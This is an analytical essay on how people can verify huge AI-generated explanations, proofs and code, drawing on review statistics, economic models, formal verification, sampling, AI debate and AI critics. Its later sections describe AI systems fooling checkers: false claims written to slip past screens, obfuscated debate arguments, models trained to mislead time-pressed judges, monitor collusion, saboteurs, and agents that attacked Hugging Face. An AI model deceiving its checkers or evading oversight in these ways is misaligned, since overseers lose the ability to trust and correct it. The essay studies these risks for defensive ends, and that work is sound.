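Traditional accounts of proof do not fit a theorem like this one. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell examine three properties that philosophers have required of a proof. Thomas Tymoczko, writing in 1979 about a proof that relied on a computer, held that a mathematician must be able to survey the whole proof and so come to know the conclusion. Kenny Easwaran required that a relevant expert could become convinced just by considering each step, without taking the author's word for anything. He also proposed that mathematicians should be able to trace any counterexample to the theorem back to the step that failed.

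All three conditions apply to one person at a time. If somebody found a finite simple group missing from the classification, one mathematician working alone would have little chance of finding the faulty step in the proof, but a group of specialists who each knew a different part of it might succeed. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that the best account of the theorem's standing has to be social.

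Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that most of what people reasonably believe rests on evidence they haven't collected themselves, since "intellect is too small and life too short" to collect all of it. Person B can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it, though B may be unable to carry out, assess or understand A's inquiry. Hardwig thinks B's belief is still rational, because otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more. He also argues that a layman who insists on thinking for himself will often end up with worse beliefs than one who defers.

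The argument applies to experts as well as laymen. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who could not have done one another's work. He thought we could say either that the group knows the result although no member does, or that each member knows it without having the evidence for it.

Hardwig also argued, oddly, that B's reasons are not evidence that the claim itself is true, because the case for it is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence than before. Anticipating objections, he added in a footnote that when two experts conflict, B's reliance on one gives no extra weight against the other. This seems right about the total stock of evidence, but B's own position does improve. If A's verdicts have been right nine times in ten, learning A's verdict should change what B expects, and an audit committee has to act on its own expectations.

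Later writers have mostly asked what makes trust of this kind reasonable. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, proposes that believing on trust can give a person justification and even knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the difficulty that any such account has to meet, which is that a hearer needs some reason to accept the word of a speaker who may be lying, mistaken or unclear. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat trust and consensus as part of the history of the classification.

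An audit exists so that people need not trust whoever supplied the explanation. A team whose members trust one another can still achieve that, because they are not the supplier and have different interests. They can also test one another, for instance by rechecking a sample of each other's pages or planting errors in them. So a team can verify an explanation that no member has checked whole. Somebody must have checked each part, and somebody must have checked that the parts fit together and cover the whole, but the quasithin case met neither condition.

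Team members also have to be more confident in each other's checks than the team hopes to be in the whole. If ten people each check a tenth of a text and their mistakes are independent, they have to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each part to be 95 per cent sure of the whole. In the experiments on reviewers described so far, no single check came close to that reliability.

Hardwig's chain also has to end with someone who possesses the evidence, and there is a real risk that it won't when AI systems do part of the checking. If the other auditors accept a section because one colleague did, and that colleague accepted it because an AI agent summarised it favourably, the chain ends with software that nobody has tested on the kind of error the section might contain.

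### When output outgrows the reviewers

Software companies have recently shown what happens to mutual checking when there is suddenly more to check. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

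The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many, and by then the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

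| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed fewer of the changes and looked at them less closely. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If each reviewer has a fixed capacity for careful review, then having 1.5 times as many reviewers for 3.1 times as many changes should cut the share of carefully reviewed changes from 39 per cent to about 19 per cent, which is close to the actual figure of 21 per cent.

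The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that later reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Human reviewers may have been catching few errors of the kind that lead to a reversal before they stopped reviewing, or automated review may have caught the same errors. There may also be errors that nobody has found, since people who no longer read the code are less likely to notice what is wrong with it. He and colleagues take the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that reversals don't capture outages, undiscovered defects or code that has become harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, whose enthusiasm for AI and unlimited tool budgets make it a favourable case, and the company did not assign AI tools to developers at random.

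Other evidence mostly points the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that share held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Part of that fall reflects new projects joining the data, since the rate fell only to about 40 per cent in projects active throughout.

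*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests in open-source projects by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged AI agents' work faster than human work on average, but that four of the five agents drew more comments than humans did. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others by the same author. These results probably differ because people give agents different tasks in different places. A quick merge may also mean an easy change or an inattentive reviewer.

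### Economic models of scarce checking

Several economists modeled this situation in 2026. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, the cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result hardly falls because it depends on human time and experience. The range of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check therefore widens, and each firm has a reason to use the unchecked output because other people bear part of the risk. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that verification stays expensive. They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that machines are taking over.

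Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of output that an organisation can check. Let m be the share of the checking that a machine can do reliably, V the available human capacity, G the number of items and κ the human effort per item. The checked share is

m + (1 − m) · V/(κG)

up to a maximum of 1. If machines can do a fifth of the checking, and people have capacity for half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. If the number of items then doubles, it drops to 40 per cent. If m is 1, it stays at 100 per cent whatever the volume. The formula takes human capacity as fixed in the short run and doesn't describe how bad the unchecked items are.

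Gan's own evidence shows that it is too simple to assume a fixed capacity. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. Reviews can become shallower while the number per paper stays constant, so a count of reviews is a poor measure of how much reviewers have verified.

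Journals also seem to be at their limit. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites industry figures in which invitations to review more than doubled while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024. These figures imply that reviewers agreed to about as many reviews as before, or slightly more.

In Achim's model, making research easier to produce can reduce the amount of verified knowledge, even when editors do the best they can. Researchers know how good their work is, but an editor sees only how ambitious it looks. Ambitious projects used to take weaker researchers a great deal of effort, so few attempted them, and editors could treat ambition as a rough sign of quality. With AI, weaker researchers can produce such projects easily and imitate stronger ones. The editor must then either demand still more ambitious work, which takes longer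 to review, or stop distinguishing between researchers and use more of the reviewers' time on weak papers. Either way, an hour of reviewing contributes less to science, so reviewers volunteer less time. Past a certain point, making research easier no longer increases verified knowledge and may reduce it.

The result depends on the editor being unable to see quality. If the editor can see it, making research easier never reduces verified knowledge in the model. Submission fees that rise with a project's scope can also reverse the loss. The same problem applies to safety reports. A long, careful-looking report from a developer used to be weak evidence that people had worked hard on it, but it no longer is when a model can write one overnight.

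Individual reviewers also have reasons to check too little. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In their illustration, the AI system succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. A worker who delegates, catches a share φ of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks by hand succeeds with probability

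0.65 + 0.35 × φ × 0.75

With φ = 0.5 this is 78 per cent, which is better than working alone. With φ = 0.3, the medical reviewers' rate, it is 73 per cent, which is worse, but the worker may still delegate to save effort. The model assumes that workers choose what suits them best and that their employer sees only the outcome. It predicts that a slight difference in how well two people check can lead one to review every output and the other to review none.

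Congestion also reduces checking in the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026). Each minute a reviewer spends on one item delays everything behind it, so a reviewer with a long queue rationally checks fewer items. All of these models assume that human checking capacity is scarce, but none measures it in an actual audit.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if output keeps growing. Naito points out that extra reviewers raise capacity but don't limit the growth of the load. If the volume of material doubles every year, doubling the team gains one year. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) concludes that AI must take over much of the checking, for example by rerunning experiments. Naito instead proposes that institutions fix how much they will accept for review in each period and turn the rest away.

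In an audit, such a cap would limit how many words the developer could submit. If ten auditors had seven weeks and divided the text among themselves, sharing 2 per cent of it, they could accept about 2.5 million words at c = 10 or about 500,000 at c = 50, with one person checking each page once.

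## Ways to check an explanation without reading all of it

A cap on submissions keeps a text within what a team can check, but it also limits how much a developer can explain. All the budgets so far assume that somebody has to take in every part of an explanation. Several methods avoid this by having a person examine a small part while a program, a random draw or a rival AI system covers the rest. The person still has to trust whatever covers the rest, and each method misses a different kind of fault.

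### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so exact that a program can check every step. These programs, called proof assistants, are large, but only a small part of each, the kernel, decides whether a step follows the rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, because a false step gets through only if the kernel has a bug. A person who wants to rely on the theorem has to check its statement, the definitions it uses, and the kernel, but not the proof.

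In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74 per cent, which is the density of oranges stacked in a pyramid. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of programs, data and results. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After four years the head of the panel reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published a version of the argument in 2005.

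Hales had meanwhile begun a formal proof, which he finished in 2014 with 21 collaborators. They mostly used a proof assistant called HOL Light, whose kernel has fewer than 500 lines. At 68 lines per hour, the pace of Fagan's code inspectors, one person could check the kernel in little more than a day. The statement is shorter still. It concerns any set of points that are at least 2 apart, which are the centres of spheres of radius 1. For each such set there is a constant k such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of points within a distance r of the origin is at most

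πr³/√18 + kr²

A ball of radius r has the same volume as r³ unit spheres, so the factor π/√18 is the largest share of the ball that the spheres can fill. The second term allows for the edges. A mathematician can confirm in a few minutes that this is what Kepler meant. The proof is enormous, and checking one group of its inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

The team checked one part of the argument, a classification of certain networks, in a second proof assistant, Isabelle, and translated its conclusion into HOL Light by hand. Anyone relying on the whole proof still has to confirm that the two versions of that conclusion agree. Readers know exactly which two statements to compare, whereas the classification of finite simple groups had a missing part that nobody noticed for years.

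Programmers can prove things about software in the same way. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the code of seL4 does only what a written specification allows. seL4 is the core of an operating system, the part that controls how other programs use the computer's memory and processor.

| Part of seL4 | Lines | Hours for one person at 68 lines per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4,900 | 72 |
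| Code in the language C | 8,700 | 128 |
| Proof | about 200,000 | about 2,900 |

The specification is more than half as long as the code, so the proof saves an auditor only about 56 hours of checking. Its main benefit is reliability. Fagan's teams found 82 per cent of errors in the program he reported on, whereas this proof rules out any way the code could depart from the specification. The work exposed 144 errors in the C code that earlier testing had missed. It took about 20 person-years, compared with roughly two for writing the code.

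The 2009 proof assumed that several things were correct, including the hardware, the compiler that turns C into machine instructions, and about 600 lines of low-level code. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler. Proved software tends to fail where it depends on unproved parts. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. They traced the bugs to false assumptions, mostly about places where proved code met unproved code.

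### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Formal proofs have become much faster to produce. Hales's proof took more than a decade. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said one of its models spent 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours.

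On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the manuscripts average 20 pages of 400 words, which is a guess, they contain 5.8 million words, and one mathematician working at c = 50 would need 15 years to check them.

When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer pointed out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had repaired 14 manuscripts and withdrawn three. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints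 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

Human checking has been slow and patchy. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He told New Scientist that he found seven relevant and only one of them verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The guide to the abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs, which are more than half.

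A valid Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of a school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked a version of GPT-6 Astra to translate it into Lean. The chatbot used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

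Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of its input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker result, and it is reached by a different route. The paper could still be correct, and they make no claim about that. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

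Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out comparing one particular paper with its formal version. *Unit* (2026) proposes making that comparison easier by giving each definition and lemma the same name in both versions, so that a reader can look up each step. The written proof would be longer than usual because it would have to spell out connections that mathematicians normally leave out.

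The gap between checking a result and understanding it widened further in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean that he had written with Claude. At 68 lines per hour, one person would need about 190 working years to inspect it. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it within a day or so, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had undetected bugs. The formal statement could also differ from the Riemann hypothesis, but it needs only a few lines and a definition of one function, so many people can check it.

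In October, OpenAI presented a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that the proof remains unchecked. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the proof simplified, doubts that anybody understands it. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that human experts have unpacked. An auditor who only needs to know that a claim is true can rely on a formal proof that nobody understands, but an auditor who has to judge the accompanying explanation can't.

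### Why a system's aims have no formal statement

Before a program could check a proof that an AI system's aims are acceptable, somebody would have to write that claim as a formal statement. This was easy for the Kepler conjecture, because mathematicians already agreed on what a sphere and a volume are. Some claims about AI systems are equally exact. For example, Gross and colleagues studied small models that should output the largest of four numbers. That requirement is easy to state formally, and it is possible to count the inputs on which a model fails to meet it.

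No such definition exists for "aims". The weights don't contain a labelled list of goals, and behaviour alone isn't enough to identify them. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and competence. For example, a system that skilfully pursues a goal acts exactly like one that has the opposite goal and is perfectly bad at achieving it. They also showed that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule out the second account, though people dismiss it as absurd.

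The word "acceptable" is also hard to formalize. The statement would have to describe a large part of the world formally to cover the situations in which the system might act, and people disagree about which outcomes are acceptable. In Liang's model of human effort, machine checks may keep the work of verification from growing with the size of the output. People still have to say what they want, because knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't tell them what to ask for.

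*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to prove that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The auditor's work would shift to checking the model and the specification. Both could be long, and an error in either would undermine the guarantee even if the proof were valid.

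Narrower claims are easier to state. The seL4 researchers later proved that the system can stop programs in separate compartments from passing information to one another, except possibly through timing. A similar proof might have helped OpenAI isolate the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face. But those agents communicated through a shared store of software packages, so the proof would have covered that route only if the specification's writers had thought to treat the store as a channel.

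### Random samples

When nobody can write a formal statement, an auditor can still check a random sample of an explanation's claims. If a share p of the claims is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, this chance first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. An auditor who checks 299 random claims and finds no fault can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are faulty. At 50 words per claim, the sample is about 15,000 words, which takes under two days to check at c = 10. The sample size hardly depends on the length of the document, so a text of ten million words needs about as much checking as one of a million.

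The same sample is almost useless for finding a single decisive fault. If one step in a 10,000-step explanation is wrong, a sample of 299 includes it about 3 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 9,500 steps. The auditor may also overlook a fault in the sample. The last column of the table assumes that she notices only one in three, about the rate for the medical reviewers.

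| Faulty steps among 10,000 | Chance that 299 random checks find at least one | Chance if the auditor notices one fault in three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 63% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 1 | 3% | 1% |

At that rate of detection, an auditor would need about 900 clean items to reach the confidence that a perfect checker reaches with 299. Random samples also contain few faults when faults are rare, which is when people miss the largest share of them.

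An auditor who checks a sample has to trust the list it is drawn from. If a developer leaves some records off the list, no sample will include them. The developer also must not know in advance which items she will pick. Accountants often give larger payments a higher chance of selection, since large errors matter more. Claims about an AI system have no payment amounts to rank them by, so an auditor would have to judge which ones matter most, and evidence of a hidden aim might be among those that look unimportant.

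The arithmetic also applies only to random samples. Buzzard's thirty manuscripts were those in his own field, so little can be inferred from them about the other 692. If mathematicians checked 50 randomly chosen results from those without Lean proofs and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of that group were wrong. That figure would help somebody decide whether to build on the results, but it would not show which ones were wrong.

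A checker who reads only part of a proof can miss a single mistake. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund and colleagues proved that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that avoids this problem. If the statement is false, any supposed proof in the new form has so many inconsistencies that a checker who reads a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits will reject it at least half the time. Ten independent rounds reduce the chance of missing the problem to under one in a thousand, whatever the proof's length. The method works only for claims that have a formal statement, so it can't verify a prose account of a system's aims.

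### Cheap screening before costly checks

An auditor can improve on a random sample if something inexpensive indicates where to look. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, calculates how much this can help. A screen scores K records, and people then check the B records that look most promising. A share p of all the records would be informative if checked. J measures the quality of the screen as the number of bits each score carries about whether its record is informative. The share of checked records that turn out to be informative is then at most

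p + 0.59 √(JK/B)

The first term is what random checking would achieve, and the second is the most that screening can add. Suppose that one record in ten is informative, people can check 1,000, and the screen scores 10,000. Identifying every informative record would take 0.47 bits per record, but this screen provides only 0.01. Random checks would find 100 informative records, while the formula's upper limit with screening is 286. Screening 40,000 records with the same number of checks doubles the second term and raises the limit to 472. A poor screen can therefore be valuable if it is practical to run on a great many records.

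The result holds only if the checks are accurate. The ceiling can be reached only when the screen is weak and people check the top-scored records. If people can check only a tiny fraction of the records, screening more of them helps a lot only when the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few records score far above the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the benefit grows only logarithmically. The formula measures how much people learn on average, so it doesn't guarantee that they will find a particular fault.

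For audits of AI systems, the most important condition is that nobody is trying to defeat the screen. An AI author that knew how the screen worked could write a false claim that scored as harmless, which people would then be less likely to check than under random selection. An auditor can limit this risk by reserving some checks, say 299 of the 1,000, for records drawn at random regardless of score. This protects against an author that hides many false claims, but not against one that hides only one.

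Bowman's two-hour search for saboteurs relied on a screen of this kind, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from it.

### Debate between AI systems

A second AI system can look for faults in an explanation more actively than a scoring program. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Each system is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

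Suppose a claim depends on 1,048,576 elementary facts, or 2²⁰, arranged in a tree in which every claim rests on two below it. The defender states the two claims that support the top one. The critic says which of the two is false, and the defender must then support that one with two more. After 20 such choices, the debate reaches one elementary fact, which the judge can check directly. If the top claim is false and each pair implies the claim above it, then every pair supporting a false claim contains at least one false claim, so a critic who always picks a false one will reach a false fact. If everything in the tree is true, the debate will end at a true fact whichever claims the critic picks.

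The judge also has to decide at each of the 20 levels whether the pair supports the claim above it. With 50 words per claim, the judge reads about 2,000 words, which takes an hour and a half at c = 10, whereas checking all the elementary facts would take one person about 28 years. The saving depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, because one wrong decision can send the debate down the wrong branch. A judge who is right 98 per cent of the time at each level has only a 67 per cent chance of getting all 20 right.

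Debate also depends on faults being local, meaning that a false conclusion always contains some small part that looks false when examined alone. This holds for some claims about AI systems. For example, a single transcript can refute a developer's claim that none of a million transcripts shows sabotage. It does not hold for a claim about the system described earlier, which would interfere with its successor only if three conditions held together. Each statement about a single condition might be true and the mistake might lie in how they were combined, so the judge would have to weigh all the conditions at once.

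The honest debater must also be able to find the fault. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, that dishonest ones could prevent this with what they called an obfuscated argument. The defender builds a long chain of plausible steps to a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither side can locate, though the critic may know that the conclusion is false. A judge who sides with the defender whenever this happens will accept false claims, and one who sides with the critic will reject long but sound arguments.

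*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, later weakened the assumption by giving rules under which an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. The rules cover questions that a step-by-step procedure could in principle answer by consulting human judgement along the way. The judge has to supply only a fixed number of those judgements, however long the procedure is.

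*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which one system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that claim. An honest estimator doesn't have to know which smaller claim is flawed, because it can spread its doubt over all of them.

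This protection works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities. Suppose an argument has a million independent steps that must all be right. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 1 to 0.999999, the chance that all of them hold falls to about 37 per cent, though no judge could tell an estimate of 0.999999 from an estimate of 1. Long chains of reasoning with no redundancy are the hardest to debate. They are also common in mathematics, where a formal proof can replace the debate.

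A 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also assumes that the system is used where some errors are tolerable. That may be reasonable for research assistance, where one bad experiment does limited harm, but not for decisions where a single error could be disastrous.

### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments on debate have been much simpler than the theory. A human judge typically answers multiple-choice questions about a story that only the debaters can read. The judge's lack of access to the story stands in for the gap between people and a more capable AI system.

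In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for right and wrong answers to difficult reading questions, with little opportunity to consult the text. Neither the arguments nor a second round of replies made people more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues had better results in 2023 with longer debates between people. Judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who received no arguments.

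An AI system trained to satisfy evaluators who are short of time can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval, a standard way of improving them, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The models were no more accurate after the training, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

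In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check, and an opposing version to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the deceptive model's less accurately. Training can therefore make a model's solutions easier to check, but it can also make a capable model better at misleading the people who check them.

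*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on judges with strong prior views, some mainstream and some sceptical, who assessed factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy was about 10 per cent higher overall when two AI systems argued opposing sides than when one system advised them. The gain was 15 per cent among judges with mainstream beliefs and about 5 per cent among sceptics. The result suggests that debate can be useful outside reading tests. But in all these experiments somebody already knew the right answers, and no judge had to follow an argument through 20 levels.

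### AI critics and summaries

An auditor can also use an AI system as a critic that looks for faults and reports them. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary identified about 50 per cent more flaws in it. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for code on programs in which people had deliberately inserted bugs. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer bugs that did not exist. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training examples that people had rated as flawless.

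Suppose a critic goes through an explanation of 10,000 steps, flags 300 as suspicious, and is right about ten of them. At 50 words a step and c = 10, an auditor can check the 300 in less than two days, while the whole explanation would take her 58. She can see the ten real faults for herself, and the 290 false alarms only waste her time, but she has to trust the critic about the 9,700 steps it did not flag.

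Naito objects that when one probabilistic system checks another, somebody has to verify the checker as well. A person who signs off because an unverified checker approved the work is approving something nobody has reviewed. Evidence from medicine supports the concern. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, even the least experienced group rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, that group rated 20 per cent correctly, and the most experienced group 46 per cent.

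An auditor can test a critic by planting errors, as airports test their screeners. The test is easier to run on a program than on a person, because a program doesn't get tired and can go through thousands of planted errors. But it measures only how well the critic finds the kinds of errors the auditor thought to plant, and a capable critic might recognise the planted ones.

Researchers at Redwood Research, who developed an approach called AI control, reply that the checker need not be the most capable system. They have a weaker model, which people have better grounds to think incapable of coordinated deception, read a stronger model's work and pass the most suspicious parts to people. This lowers the risk that the checker will collude with the stronger model, but a weaker model will also miss more of what the stronger one hides.

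Another reply is that the help should consist of evidence a person can check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to verify factual claims with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed them its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed them only the search results and the evidence it had found. However, the evidence took longer to read than a verdict, so it saved less time.

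Summaries are harder to defend against Naito's objection, because an omission leaves nothing for the reader to check. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals and found that many stated conclusions more broadly than the research supported. Where a text also had a summary written by a person, the AI versions were almost five times as likely to do this. An auditor can reduce the risk by breaking the summary into levels. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise books by condensing short sections, then condensing those summaries, so that a person could check each summary against a few pages. But a detail omitted at the lowest level is missing from every level above it, so a person who checks only the top few levels won't see it.

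If the material keeps growing, such tools, like extra reviewers, only postpone the point at which reviewers fall behind. Naito calculates that a tool that permanently cut the reviewers' load by 95 per cent would postpone it by about 11 years if the material grew by 30 per cent a year, and by little more than four years if it doubled every year.

Physicists faced Naito's question in November, when OpenAI had a committee examine a 1,147-page AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics underlying much of particle physics. The committee concluded that the proof was correct, citing its formal verification in Lean. HeadTopics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result*, a repost of a Scientific American article, reports that the committee also used OpenAI's own Astra model to help digest the Lean code, and conceded that it still lacked a deep understanding of how the proof worked.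 The conclusion does not depend on Astra being right, as long as people have checked the formal statement and the kernel. Errors by Astra could still affect the committee's published explanation of how the proof works, and Astra comes from the same company as the proof.
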